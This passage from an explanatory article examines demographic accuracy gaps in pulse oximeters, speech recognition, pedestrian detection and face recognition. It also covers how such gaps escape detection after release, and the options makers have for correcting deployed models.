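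In 1990 Jubran and Tobin compared oximeter readings with blood samples from patients on ventilators. Errors of more than four percentage points were over twice as common in Black patients (27%) as in white patients (11%). *Reliability of noninvasive oximetry in black subjects during exercise and hypoxia* (1991) describes tests on 33 young Black men, who pedaled exercise bikes while breathing gas mixtures that simulated sea level or high altitude. The researchers believed theirs was the first study to address skin pigmentation specifically.

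In 2013 the FDA recommended, but did not require, that makers test oximeters on people with a range of skin tones. Sleep Review describes a search of the agency's public summaries for 17 terms relating to race, ethnicity or skin color. Of the summaries since 2016, 25% contained at least one of these terms, up from 4.1% before the recommendation.

### The 2020 comparison and what followed

Sjoding and colleagues drew wide attention to the problem with a 2020 study. *Ninety years of pulse oximetry*, a history, reprints the study's main chart. They searched hospital records for oximeter readings with an arterial blood sample taken within ten minutes. Among readings of 92% to 96%, they counted how often the true saturation was below 88%, a dangerous condition called occult (hidden) hypoxemia.

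| Source of records | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan Hospital, 2020 | 88 of 749 (11.7%) | 99 of 2,778 (3.6%) |
| Intensive care units at 178 hospitals, 2014–2015 | 160 of 939 (17.0%) | 546 of 8,795 (6.2%) |

Hidden hypoxemia was about three times as common in Black patients as in White patients. Adjusting the Michigan figures for age, sex and circulatory condition hardly changed them.

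The percentages depend on how common low oxygen was among the patients, as well as on the device's accuracy. If it was more common among the Black patients, more of their normal-looking readings would have been wrong even if the oximeter was equally accurate for all patients. The mix of cases distorted precision in the Bogotá skin images in the same way. The records are also a selected sample, because doctors take arterial blood mainly from patients they are worried about. But in Michigan the AUC for detecting a saturation below 88% was also lower for Black patients, 0.84 compared with 0.89. AUC does not depend on how common the condition is, so the mix of cases is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

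Studies of other records mostly agree. *Racial bias and reproducibility in pulse oximetry among medical and surgical inpatients* found more hidden hypoxemia in Black patients on the general wards of US veterans' hospitals between 2013 and 2019. Checking the oximeter once against a blood sample did not solve the problem. Even when the two had recently agreed closely, a later normal oximeter reading was more likely to miss low blood oxygen in a Black patient than in a white one.

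*Performance of pulse oximeters as a function of race* compared patients by recorded skin color instead of race and found no clinically significant difference at one hospital. However, 90% of the measurements came from patients with lighter skin, and the hospital used a single advanced oximeter model, so the study is weak evidence about people with the darkest skin or about other models.

*Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Occult Hypoxemia Prevalence and Clinical Outcomes*, a review of earlier studies, found fairly consistent evidence that patients with hidden hypoxemia (low blood oxygen that a pulse oximeter misses) do worse than those without it. It did not find enough evidence for firm conclusions about how much the racial difference in oximeter readings affects patients' health.

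### Prospective tests with measured skin tone

In a prospective study, researchers plan the measurements in advance instead of relying on existing hospital records. Two of the largest earlier prospective studies had conflicting results. A study of 394 intensive-care patients found larger errors in people with darker skin, while a study of 400 hospital patients found no effect. Both relied on subjective judgments of skin tone.

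Martin, Doidge and colleagues (2026), in *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters*, tested five models of fingertip oximeter that the NHS had given to COVID-19 patients for use at home. They recruited 903 patients in 24 English intensive care units and deliberately included many people with darker skin, choosing coverage over a sample that mirrored the population. They took 5,656 blood samples, which gave 11,018 comparisons with oximeter readings because most patients wore two oximeters.

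An instrument measured the color of each patient's hand. The researchers converted its readings to an angle,

skin tone angle = arctan((*L* − 50)/*b*),

where *L* is lightness and *b* is yellowness. A higher angle means lighter skin. They compared a typical patient with light skin (46°) and one with dark skin (−44°).

At the same true saturation, the oximeters read 0.6 to 1.5 percentage points higher on dark skin than on light skin. This small difference led to many more missed cases. NHS guidance told patients at home to seek medical help at a reading of 94% or lower. When the true saturation was 92% or lower, some readings were still above 94% and would not have prompted patients to seek help. Depending on the oximeter model, this happened in 1.2% to 26.9% of readings on light skin and 7.6% to 62.2% of readings on dark skin.

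A small upward shift in readings can move many of them above a threshold when many lie close to it. In an invented example, a patient's true saturation is 91%, and readings vary around their average with a standard deviation of two percentage points. If the average reading is 92%, about 16% of readings will be above 94%. If the average is 93.5%, about 40% will be.

All five oximeter models read too low at high saturations. Readings shifted upward on dark skin, which partly cancelled that error, and false alarms became rarer as skin tone darkened. Martin and colleagues therefore reject the simple claim that oximeters work worse on dark skin. But the AUC tended to be lower for darker skin, so using a different threshold for each skin tone would probably not remove the whole gap.

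Intensive-care patients often have poor circulation in their fingers, which worsens the skin-related error, so the gap may be smaller for people at home. The study also provides little evidence about severe cases, because only 95 of the blood samples had a saturation below 88%.

### How the standard test missed the gap

Manufacturers have long judged oximeters by the root mean square error, which is the square root of the average squared difference between each reading and the true saturation. The square of this figure equals the squared average error plus the squared spread of the errors around that average, and in practice the spread is the larger term.

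Suppose that the spread is 2.5 points for everyone, and that readings are correct on average for light skin but 1.5 points too high for dark skin. If 15% of the test measurements come from people with dark skin, the overall figure is

√(0.85 × 2.5² + 0.15 × (2.5² + 1.5²)) = 2.57.

If there were no difference between the groups, the summary figure would be 2.50. A reviewer who saw only the summary figure would have no reason to suspect a problem. Until 2026 the international standard required measurements from only ten people and did not mention skin tone, so the validation set could leave out dark-skinned people entirely. Even if the set had included them, the summary figure would barely have revealed the gap.

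### Whether the calibration data were to blame

The formula for *R* is supposed to cancel out the effect of skin. If pigment blocks half the red light, the pulsing and steady parts of the red signal both halve, and *R* stays the same. An experiment on live pigs, *Characterizing the influence of skin pigmentation on pulse oximetry*, showed that this cancellation is incomplete. Pigment made the red signal less sensitive to changes in oxygen, so the oximeter's output changed less than it should. A reading that falls too little as oxygen falls is too high at low saturations, which is the pattern Martin and colleagues found in patients.

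The light source may contribute to the error. *Ninety years of pulse oximetry* describes a simulation by Bierman and colleagues in which the size of the error depended on how wide a band of wavelengths the source emitted. This is probably because pigment absorbs the shorter wavelengths in the band more strongly, so the light that gets through differs slightly in color from the light the device was calibrated for.

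This physical cause limits what better calibration data could achieve. Suppose that an *R* of 0.8 means a saturation of 90% in someone with light skin and 88.5% in someone with dark skin. A curve fitted to light-skinned volunteers will be 1.5 points too high for people with dark skin. A curve fitted to equal numbers of both will give about 89.25%, which is wrong by 0.75 points for both groups. No curve that uses *R* alone can be right for both. The device would need more information about the skin, or a different light source.

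*Racial effects on Masimo pulse oximetry* (Barker and Wilson, 2022) presents the best case for balanced calibration. The study tested a Masimo oximeter that the company had calibrated on nearly equal numbers of people with dark and light skin. Masimo employed both researchers. In 75 healthy volunteers, the average error was −0.20 percentage points for Black participants and −0.05 for white participants. The study did not include a version of the same oximeter calibrated mainly on light-skinned people, so it cannot establish that the balance made the difference. It also took place in a laboratory and did not include patients with poor circulation.

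Light absorption by skin is therefore a demonstrated cause. An unrepresentative calibration sample is another plausible cause, but nobody has isolated its effect. FDA's *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (2025) cautions that an association between a trait and accuracy doesn't always imply causation. The agency's advisers had named poor circulation as another factor.

### The response of regulators and makers

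The FDA issued a safety warning about oximeters in February 2021 and consulted outside experts in 2022 and 2024. Its draft guidance of January 2025 recommends testing new models on at least 150 healthy people with varied skin tones and showing that accuracy does not differ too much between skin tones. The agency also asked manufacturers to evaluate oximeters already on sale and submit the data, and it plans to publish an online list of models that perform evenly across skin tones, according to MedTech Dive.

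The guidance was still a draft in October 2026. Taylor reported that finalizing it is only a second-tier priority for fiscal year 2027, meaning the agency will do so if resources permit. Martin and colleagues consider the draft's limit too lenient. For the saturations they studied, it would accept a difference of 1.5 points across 100 degrees of skin tone. That is at the upper end of the differences they found, and those differences were accompanied by large differences in missed cases.

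The international standard changed sooner. The third edition of ISO's *Medical electrical equipment* (2026), published in April, requires more test participants with a more even spread of skin tones, lowers the permitted overall error and makes manufacturers calculate how much the error differs between skin tones. In June Medtronic announced FDA clearance for an oximeter with a new processor that uses characteristics of each patient's signal. The company acknowledged that skin tone has historically affected the performance of the industry's oximeters. Its own studies included people across the full range of skin tones, but the record of earlier oximeters is a reason to wait for outside tests on patients.

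Errors in an oximeter also affect other devices and diagnoses that use its readings. *Pulse oximetry may miss sleep apnea in Black patients* (Healthcare in Europe, November 2026) reports on sleep studies by researchers at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Boston. Of the breathing interruptions visible in airflow, scoring based on oxygen readings detected about 20% fewer in Black participants than in white participants. A model trained with such scores as ground truth would learn the same error.

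Wearables with light sensors like those in pulse oximeters have been studied much less. In *Impact of Skin Pigmentation on Pulse Oximetry Blood Oxygenation*, Singh, Bennett and colleagues (2024) found 23 oximeter studies with 59,684 people, but only four studies of pulse-rate accuracy in wearables, with 176 people. Hospitals take blood samples for other reasons, and these can also be used to check oximeter readings, but nobody routinely collects equivalent reference measurements for smartwatches.

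### Outside tests of speech recognition

Speech recognition can be checked against a human transcript. In 2020 Koenecke and colleagues tested speech recognition from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft, whose software is used in many phones and smart speakers. They used interviews with 73 Black and 42 white Americans, and matched the recordings by the speakers' age and sex. The average word error rate was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers.

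The researchers then compared identical short phrases spoken by Black and white speakers. The gap remained, so differences in grammar and vocabulary could not explain it. They suspected that the companies had trained the part of the software that interprets sound on too few Black speakers. This is a reasonable inference, but outsiders could not test it by inspecting the training data or retraining the models on a different mix of speakers.

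Speech recognition still works less well for some groups of speakers. In a 2026 survey of more than 400 studies, Lin and colleagues describe higher error rates for speakers of African American English and regional dialects, and frequent failures for people who stutter. The gap between Black and Asian speakers in the Whisper tests described earlier was also reported in 2026. Lin and colleagues trace part of the problem to training data that favors prestigious accents. They also describe models that were trained on people reading aloud but then used on spontaneous or impaired speech. For the commercial products, the role of training data is well supported but not confirmed.

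Some failures do not show up in word error rates. A voice assistant usually judges whether a user has finished speaking by the length of a pause. It therefore cuts off someone who pauses mid-sentence for cognitive reasons, even though it may transcribe the fragment perfectly.

### Outside tests of pedestrian detection

A car's automatic emergency braking has to detect people on the road. In *Bias Behind the Wheel* (2025), Li and colleagues tested eight research pedestrian detectors on 8,311 street images, labelling the people by age, sex and skin tone where they could. The clearest gap was by age, with the detectors missing a share of children about 20 percentage points higher than the share of adults. Training data with few children could cause this, but so could children's smaller size in the images. The test did not vary the training data, so it cannot separate the two explanations. Manufacturers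 do not disclose how closely their own detectors resemble these research models.

In tests published in January 2025, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research group funded by insurers, drove three car models at night toward a dummy that crossed the road in different clothing. A Honda and a Mazda hit the dummy in 84% and 88% of the runs, while a Subaru avoided it in all but one. Reflective strips, which make people easier for drivers to see, did not reliably help the Honda and Mazda avoid the dummy and sometimes seemed to make them more likely to hit it.

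This gap involves conditions rather than groups of people, and it matters most to road workers and others who wear reflective clothing. Possible causes include missing training examples, the camera's response to bright reflections, and the software's rules for braking. The difference between the Subaru and the other cars shows that the problem is avoidable, but not which component was responsible.

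### The US standards institute's tests of face recognition

Face recognition software compares two images and reports a match if their similarity score is above a threshold. It can wrongly match images of two different people (a false match) or fail to match two images of the same person (a false non-match). In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published results by demographic group for 189 algorithms from 99 developers, using about 18 million photographs from government records of more than 8 million people.

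With many face recognition algorithms, false matches were 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and African American faces as for white faces when the same threshold was used for everyone. False non-matches varied much less between groups. If a door lock falsely accepted one in 100,000 strangers from one group, a hundredfold difference would mean that it accepted one in 1,000 from another.

NIST also found that some algorithms developed in China had no such increase in false matches for East Asian faces. This suggests that the faces available to developers affect the error rate, since companies in China probably trained on more East Asian people. But NIST tests finished software without seeing its training data, and companies in different countries differ in other ways. Unrepresentative training data is therefore only a suspected cause, though the evidence is stronger than for pedestrian detection.

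NIST continues to test new algorithms and publishes demographic results for them, so buyers can compare products. Differences between demographic groups still matter in practice. In December 2025, the British government published a test that found large gaps in false matches in software for police face searches.

### Why makers seldom see these failures

In all these cases, outsiders had the correct answers, which the company that sells a device usually lacks. A watch that raises no alarm cannot record whether its owner fell, and a keyword spotter that misses "call help" treats the sound as background noise. The maker can collect complaints about false alarms because users hear them, but it has little evidence of missed events.

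The missing record also makes missed events look like events that never happened. Suppose a fall detector sends 76 alarms a month from one group of users. The maker's data would be the same whether the group had 80 falls and the detector caught 95% of them, or had 95 falls and the detector caught 80%.

Even when a maker learns that its device failed, it may not know for whom. Few makers ask users about race, accent or disability, and there are good privacy reasons not to. *Smartphone tristimulus colorimetry for skin-tone analysis at common pulse oximetry anatomical sites* notes that clinics also don't routinely measure skin pigmentation or consistently record it. Researchers then have to use race as a stand-in, although skin tone varies widely within each racial category.

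Many devices also process their data locally, which protects users' privacy and saves battery power but means the maker never receives the recordings that would reveal a problem. Others, like the Pixel Watch, share only the events they have recognized. A voice assistant that uploads audio after detecting its wake word will upload much more from people whose speech it recognizes than from people whose speech it doesn't.

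When a product works badly for people, they often stop using it without telling anyone. They may blame their own voice or assume the device is no good. The maker's figures improve when they leave, because the remaining users are those the product works well for.

### How an average dilutes a small group

Suppose that a detector misses 20% of events for 2% of its users and 5% for everyone else, and that all users have equally many events. The average miss rate is

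2% × 20% + 98% × 5% = 5.3%.

If the small group had the same miss rate as everyone else, the average would be 5.0%. A maker would need about 20,000 events with known answers to measure the average to within 0.3 percentage points, and would also need to know to expect 5.0%. Changes in season or product mix could easily shift the average by 0.3 points.

Reviewing individual failures does not help much either. Of 10,000 events, 200 come from the small group and lead to 40 misses, while the other 9,800 lead to 490. Only about one miss in 13 involves the small group, so an engineer who examined 50 misses at random would see about four from that group, probably with nothing in the record to connect them. If half the group stopped using the product, the average miss rate would fall from 5.3% to about 5.15%.

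Among 100 events from the group alone, by contrast, the maker would expect 20 misses instead of five.

### Adverse-event reports and recalls

In the United States, manufacturers and hospitals must report certain deaths, injuries and malfunctions involving medical devices to the FDA, which publishes the reports in a database. The audit of 691 AI devices described earlier found 489 such reports about 36 of the devices, covering 458 malfunctions, 30 injuries and one death. It found no reports about the other 655.

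Manufacturers had recalled 40 of the 691 devices a total of 113 times, including 85 recalls for software faults. Typical problems included lost scans, images flipped left to right and incorrect doses. At least one recall was for low sensitivity that delayed diagnosis. Manufacturers had recalled 39% of the devices with reported adverse events, compared with 4% of the others.

In a 2025 study in *JAMA Health Forum*, Lee and colleagues found that 60 of 950 AI devices had been recalled, with 182 recalls in total. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorization, and the most common reason was errors in diagnosis or measurement. This suggests that the recall system can catch wrong outputs. But that category also includes software bugs that give every patient a wrong measurement, so the count does not show how often poor performance in one group led to a recall.

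A gap in accuracy between patient groups appears in the reports only if someone notices that the device was wrong, blames the device and files a report that identifies the patient's group. When a scanner won't start, users immediately notice the problem and blame the device. A tumor that the device missed may be discovered a year later, and the doctor may attribute the error to a difficult case, especially if a radiologist missed the tumor too.

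Suppose the detector in the dilution example encounters a million events, and one in 1,000 of its misses leads to a report. It misses 53,000 events, which produces about 53 reports, four of them from the small group. The database does not record how many people used the device or how often, so nobody can calculate an error rate from those four reports. If members of the group are less likely to complain, or doctors are less likely to believe them, there may be no reports from the group at all.

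Adverse-event reports therefore help find sudden, visible faults but are poor at revealing a higher error rate in a minority of users. The absence of reports for 655 devices is little evidence that they work equally well for everyone. Hospitals used oximeters on enormous numbers of patients for decades, for example, but the evidence that led to the FDA's warning came from researchers who compared readings with blood samples.

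### The FDA's request for comment

In 2025 the FDA asked the public how to measure the performance of AI medical devices in use, with comments due by December 1. Yoo and Bailey summarize the questions for the law firm Fenwick in *FDA Requests Public Comment on How to Measure and Manage Performance*. The agency wanted to know which measures companies already use and over what period, where their data come from, when human experts review the results, and what change in performance triggers a closer look. It also asked about obstacles, including patient privacy and the difficulty of combining data from different hospital systems.

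The questions addressed the central problem, but the request created no obligations. In draft guidance from January 2025, the FDA had already suggested that manufacturers set up a monitoring plan to detect changes in performance, look for causes such as shifts in the patient population, and correct them. Yoo and Bailey thought the agency might eventually require such plans in applications.

In October 2026, the FDA made finalizing that draft guidance a priority. It also planned a first draft of advice on generative AI and invited comments on its priorities until November 30. Manufacturers still had no general duty to measure the error rate for each group after release.

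### Estimating accuracy without labels

Correct answers are expensive, so researchers have developed ways to estimate a model's accuracy from its outputs alone. The simplest uses the model's confidence. If a model is well calibrated, predictions made with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time, so the average confidence equals the expected accuracy:

estimated accuracy = sum of the confidence in each prediction / number of predictions.

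Suppose that on the validation set a model makes 80% of its predictions with 98% confidence and 20% with 70% confidence. Its estimated accuracy is 0.8 × 98% + 0.2 × 70%, or 92.4%. If the two kinds of prediction become equally common after release, the estimate falls to 84%. The maker can then tell that something has changed without labelling any new examples.

In 2022 Garg and colleagues proposed a variant that depends less on exact calibration. The developer measures accuracy on labelled validation data, for example 92%, then finds the confidence level that 92% of those examples exceed. The share of new, unlabelled examples above that level is the estimated accuracy in use. In their tests on images and text, these estimates were considerably more accurate than those from earlier methods.

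Both methods assume that confidence means the same thing in the field as it did in validation. This is reasonable if the new inputs are a different mix of familiar cases, such as more blurred images. The assumption fails if the model is confidently wrong about a kind of case it never learned. For example, when a wheelchair user slides to the floor, a fall detector might give 98% confidence that nothing has happened. After 100 such slides, the average-confidence method would estimate that 98 predictions were correct, although the detector had missed every fall.

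Even a better formula would still need an assumption. If two populations produce identical readings but have different correct answers, any method that uses only the readings and the model's outputs must give the same estimate for both. For the same reason, λ in Ben-David and colleagues' bound can't be known without labelled data.

Makers can also monitor a device's inputs and raise a warning when they no longer resemble earlier ones. This works well for detecting a new scanner or a broken microphone, but less well for detecting a group that was missing from the training data and has used the device from the start, because the mix of inputs doesn't change. Comparing inputs with the training set could reveal the group if its inputs look unusual, but a group that makes up 2% of users may hardly alter the overall distribution.

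The methods are therefore best for deciding when and where to collect correct answers. For a fall detector, the maker could ask a random sample of owners each month whether they had fallen, and compare their answers with the alarms. The sample would have to include owners whose watches had raised no alarm. A random sample of 1,000 falls would contain about 20 from a group that makes up 2% of users. The detector would be expected to miss four of those 20 at a 20% miss rate and one at a 5% rate, too close to tell apart reliably. With 200 falls from people recruited specifically from that group, the expected misses would be 40 and 10.

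## Correcting a model that is already in devices

Suppose the maker of a fall detector learns that the device misses 40 of 200 falls in one group, when it should miss about ten. The table lists the maker's options, roughly in order of how much each one changes. The last column applies to medical devices in the United States, where a "submission" is an application to the FDA. Most consumer gadgets need no approval for any of these changes.

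| Correction | Data needed | Can it help a missing population? | What the device must support | US approval for a medical device |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warn users or narrow the approved use | Evidence of the failure | Only by steering people away from the device | Nothing | Usually none in advance |
| Switch the function off | Evidence of the failure | It ends the errors and the benefits | A remote setting or an update | Usually none in advance |
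| Move the decision threshold | Labelled events and non-events from the group | Partly, at the price of more false alarms | An adjustable setting | New submission if safety or effectiveness could change significantly, unless a change control plan covers it |
| Recalibrate | Often a few hundred labelled cases | Yes, if the group's scores are merely shifted | An adjustable setting, and often knowledge of the user's group | Same as for the threshold |
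| Retrain part of the model | A modest number of labelled examples from the group | Yes, if the untouched layers respond to the right signals | Replacement of some weights | Same as for the threshold |
| Retrain on new data and send an update | Many labelled examples from the group | Yes, if the sensor records what matters | Replacement of the whole model | Same as for the threshold |
| Adapt on the device | Labelled examples from each user | Yes, for users who can supply them | Enough memory and power for training | Advance authorization of the learning method |
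| Replace hardware | Tests of the new part on the group, and often new training data | Yes, if the old sensor was at fault | A replaceable part, or a new device | Often a new submission |
| Recall | Evidence of a defect | Depends on the remedy | A way to reach the owners | None to begin, but the remedy may need it |

### Warnings and restrictions

A maker can issue a warning within days, while engineers are still looking for the cause. The warning doesn't change the model's predictions, so it helps only if users read it and have an alternative. A wheelchair user warned that a watch may miss a slide to the floor can buy a pendant with an emergency button. But a nurse warned that an oximeter may read too high on dark skin still has to rely on it if nobody can take a blood sample.

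The maker can also narrow the approved use, for example by withdrawing its claim that an X-ray product works for children. American doctors may still use the product on children if they judge it appropriate, so the change is more likely to shift responsibility than to prevent errors. Narrowing the use can also remove the maker's reason to collect the missing data, because the excluded group is no longer officially part of the target population.

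Switching the function off is justified only if wrong outputs do more harm than no outputs. The fall detector still detects 160 of the group's 200 falls, and without it all 200 would go undetected. Switching off face recognition is easier to justify in a door lock that opens for strangers' faces, because the owner can go back to using a key.

### Moving the decision threshold

Moving the threshold is often the cheapest way to change what a device does. Suppose that a detector's non-events score 0 on average in two groups of users. True events average 2.0 in group A and 1.4 in group B, perhaps because people in group B fall more gently than those in the training set. All scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The share of scores above a threshold *t* is then

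Φ(average − *t*),

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*.

| Threshold | Events detected in group A | Events detected in group B | False alarms among non-events |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 84% | 66% | 16% |
| 0.4 | 95% | 84% | 34% |

The lower threshold gives group B the detection rate that group A had before, but it more than doubles false alarms for everyone. Because most devices process far more non-events than events, the added false alarms can far outnumber the added detections. If group B makes up a tenth of users and the device scores 100 non-events for every true event, each additional detection comes with roughly 170 additional false alarms. Some owners would probably turn the detector off because of the false alarms.

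The gap between the groups narrows from 19 percentage points to 10, but the model is no better at distinguishing events from non-events in group B. Its AUC stays at 0.92 for group A and 0.84 for group B, wherever the maker sets the threshold.

### Separate thresholds

The maker could keep the threshold at 1.0 for group A and use 0.4 for group B. The device would then detect 84% of events in both groups, and only group B would get the extra false alarms. But the device needs the wearer's group to choose the threshold, and in use it may have only sensor readings, even if the validation set recorded each person's group.

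A device could ask about the user's traits during setup, but some owners will decline to answer and others will lend the device to a relative. One person's answers also won't describe everyone who uses a shared device, such as a kitchen speaker. A sensor can measure some traits, as an instrument did for skin tone in the English oximeter study.

The device could also infer the group from its readings. If it is right 80% of the time in both groups, it will detect 80% of group B's events instead of 84%, and group A's false alarms will rise from 16% to 20%. The model that infers the group needs training examples from group B too, and a shortage of those may have caused the original problem.

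Even when the group is known, people may object to treating users differently based on it. Many spirometers, which measure breathing, long used reference values that depended on the patient's race. In 2023 the American Thoracic Society recommended that clinicians use race-neutral values instead.

A setting that each user can adjust doesn't require group labels. Google's smart speakers, for example, let owners adjust how readily the device responds to its wake phrase, so someone whose speech often fails to trigger it can raise the sensitivity. This works because the owner notices the failure, whereas the wearer of a fall detector can't safely find out how many falls it misses.

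### Recalibrating and retraining

Recalibration changes how the device converts a model's raw score into a probability or measurement. A common method, Platt scaling, fits two constants, *a* and *b*, in the formula

probability = 1 / (1 + e^−(*a* × score + *b*)).

Fitting two constants takes far less data than fitting a network's thousands or millions of weights. If *a* is positive, a higher score still means a higher probability, so a single curve for all users leaves the cases ranked in the same order. For an alarm, such a curve can do no more than a new threshold could.

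A separate curve for group B would work well if all of the group's scores were too low by the same amount. If its non-events averaged −0.6 and its events averaged 1.4, adding 0.6 to each score would give it the same results as group A. In the example above, only the events score lower, so adding 0.6 would also increase the number of false alarms. A maker needs labelled events and non-events from the group to tell which situation applies.

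Retraining part of a model usually means replacing only the last layer. A last layer that converts 64 numbers into scores for 12 words has only 780 weights, including one constant for each word, so the update is tiny. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson found in 2022 that retraining this layer on a small, balanced dataset could match much more elaborate methods of stopping image networks from relying on shortcuts such as the background. The earlier layers had already learned to detect the relevant features, but the old last layer gave them too little weight.

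Replacing only the last layer of a model will not work if the earlier layers never learned the relevant features. The experiments by Alloula and colleagues also suggest that a developer who does this can gain less from new examples. The developer will probably have to retrain all the layers for a group that sounds or moves unlike anyone in the training set.

Full retraining needs real examples from the underrepresented group, because reweighting existing data cannot help when the group is missing from it. The developer then has to compress the new model and validate it again, since fine-tuning after pruning can restore accuracy unevenly. The new model must also fit on the old hardware. Many devices keep the old version until they have checked the new one, so that an interrupted download does not disable them. Storing both versions takes twice the space.

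If the sensor is at fault, the maker needs a different microphone or light source, as in the redesigned oximeters, and usually has to recalibrate or retrain the model for the new part. People who own the old version benefit only if the maker replaces it.

### Adapting to one user

A model can also learn from the person who uses it, even if the maker never identified that person's group. Tobin and Tomanek, two Google researchers, tested this in 2022 by training a separate speech recognition model for each of 195 people with speech impairments. With three to four minutes of a speaker's recordings, 63% of the models reached the researchers' target accuracy for controlling home devices, and with 18 to 20 minutes, 79% did.

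These results are encouraging for people whom ordinary speech datasets largely omit, although about a fifth of the speakers still fell short. The method suits speech because the device can show the user a sentence to read aloud, which provides both a recording and its correct transcript. It does not suit fall detection, because a frail person cannot safely be asked to fall 20 times to provide examples.

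Adapting a model on the device also makes it harder to validate. After a few months, every device has a slightly different model, and the maker can test only the learning procedure and a sample of its results. If a device learns from its own unconfirmed predictions, its confidence in a wrong prediction can steadily increase.

### When devices supply the new data

Devices in use can supply new training data from the people the model has to serve, but several selection effects determine whose data reaches the maker. The detection rates below come from the threshold example, and the other percentages are invented.

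| Step | Group B | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| The device has an internet connection | 60% | 90% |
| The owner agrees to share data | 20% | 40% |
| The device detects the event | 66% | 84% |
| The event reaches the maker | 8% | 30% |

If group B has 10% of all events, it supplies only 2.8% of those the maker receives. Training on the received events would reproduce the imbalance the maker wanted to correct.

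The events that arrive from group B are also unusual for the group. Only events that score above the threshold get through, and these average 1.96, while all of the group's events average 1.4. An engineer who looked only at the events that arrived would think that group B falls almost as hard as group A.

Labelling can make the problem worse. If the developer treats every period without an alarm as a non-event, 34 of every 100 events in group B enter the new training set with the wrong label, and the next model learns to ignore similar events. The developer can reduce this error by leaving uncertain periods out or by asking a random sample of owners what happened.

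Some companies use federated learning to avoid collecting recordings. Each device trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends back only the changes to the weights, which a server averages. This protects privacy but does not remove selection bias. In 2018 Google engineers described training a phone keyboard's next-word predictor this way. A phone could take part only while it was idle, charging and on an unmetered network, and it needed at least 2 gigabytes of memory. These rules spare the user's battery and data allowance, but they exclude people with cheap phones or no Wi-Fi at home.

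The finished update may also miss some devices. Watches that rarely connect keep the old model, and hospitals often keep scanners off the internet for security, so a technician may have to visit to install it. The maker also monitors the update mainly on devices that installed it and send data back. It could therefore see errors fall while the people the correction was meant to help still have the old version.

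### Updates that harm other users

An update can make a model more accurate overall and still introduce new errors. Suppose the old model is right on 9,400 of 10,000 validation cases and the new one on 9,550. The gain of 1.5 percentage points could consist of 350 corrected cases and 200 new mistakes. If 60 of those mistakes and none of the corrections are in a group with 500 cases, that group's error rate rises by 12 percentage points.

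Small models are especially prone to this because they have few weights to share among different tasks. A network can also become less accurate for earlier users if a developer keeps training it only on the new group's data, an effect called catastrophic forgetting. Developers usually counter it by mixing old examples with the new ones.

Before releasing an update, a careful maker runs the old and new models on the same cases and limits how much worse any group's results may become. The test needs enough cases from each group to rule out a larger loss. Suppose a group has 400 cases, and the update corrects 12 errors and introduces 12 new ones. The measured change is zero, with a standard error of √24/400, or 1.2 percentage points. At the usual one-sided 95% confidence level, the maker can rule out a loss of more than about two points. With 100 cases and the same proportions, it could rule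 out only a loss of more than about four points.

A maker that reuses one validation set for every update gradually turns it into a tuning set, because it releases only versions that do well on those cases. Including some new cases in each round reduces this problem.

If the device has spare memory and power, makers can also run the new model silently beside the old one and compare their outputs. More often they use a staged release, sending the update to perhaps 1% of devices and stopping if problems appear. This quickly reveals crashes, battery drain and a surge of false alarms, but it is poor at revealing missed events in a small group. In a two-week release to 10,000 watches whose owners average half a fall a year, about 190 falls will occur, and only about four of them will involve a group that makes up 2% of owners.

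### Companies' responses to the Gender Shades audit

Companies seldom publish error rates for each demographic group before and after a correction, but outsiders have tested the same face analysis products twice. In May 2017 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested software from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii that classified faces as male or female. Their study, Gender Shades, used photographs of members of parliament from African and European countries, with nearly equal numbers of lighter- and darker-skinned people. Error rates were highest for darker-skinned women.

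The researchers sent their paper to the companies in December 2017 and published it in February 2018, naming the companies. Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 (*Actionable Auditing*, 2019). By then, all three companies had released new versions, IBM after 66 days and the other two after about 190.

| Company | Gap between the best- and worst-served groups, May 2017 | Gap in August 2018 |
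|---|---|---|
| IBM | 34.4 points | 16.7 points |
| Microsoft | 20.8 points | 1.5 points |
| Megvii | 33.7 points | 3.6 points |

Error rates for darker-skinned women fell by 18 to 30 percentage points. Results for lighter-skinned men were already very good and hardly changed, so on this test the correction did not make the products meaningfully worse for them. In August 2018, products from Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, had error-rate gaps of 31.4 and 22.5 points between these two groups.

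Raji and Buolamwini credit the public naming of companies for the quick response. The timing supports this, but nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos with these photographs in 2017, so the comparison cannot show how much the audit achieved. IBM and Microsoft emphasized more varied training data, but outsiders could not see what else they had changed, so the effect of the data is also uncertain.

A correction can also look better or worse depending on which predictions the tester counts. IBM reported an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women on its own version of the test, while the repeat audit found 17.0%. IBM had counted only predictions made with more than 99% confidence.

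Collecting more varied data also caused problems. IBM built a dataset of faces from photographs on Flickr, whose users had not agreed to this use. The company left the face recognition market in 2020. In 2022 Microsoft announced that it would retire features that infer gender and age, including the function that the audit had tested.

All these products were online services, so each company could replace one central model. A device with its own copy would have kept making the old errors until someone updated it.

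### The British police face-search system

The British police also use a central server for face searches, which should make a correction simple. An officer submits a picture of an unknown person, perhaps from a security camera. The software compares it with about 19 million photographs of people in custody and lists the closest matches above a similarity threshold. Police carry out around 25,000 such searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of a test of the system.

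The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes the test. The laboratory photographed 401 volunteers and searched for them among roughly 180,000 images. The volunteer was in the collection for 3,513 searches and absent for 3,914, in which any match was false. The table shows how the threshold affected results for some of the groups.

| Threshold | Right person found, all volunteers | Right person found, Black men | False match, Black women | False match, white women |
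|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 83.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 95.3% | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 98.9% | 9.9% | 0.1% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 99.5% | 38.5% | 3.2% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 99.9% | 71.6% | 14.9% |

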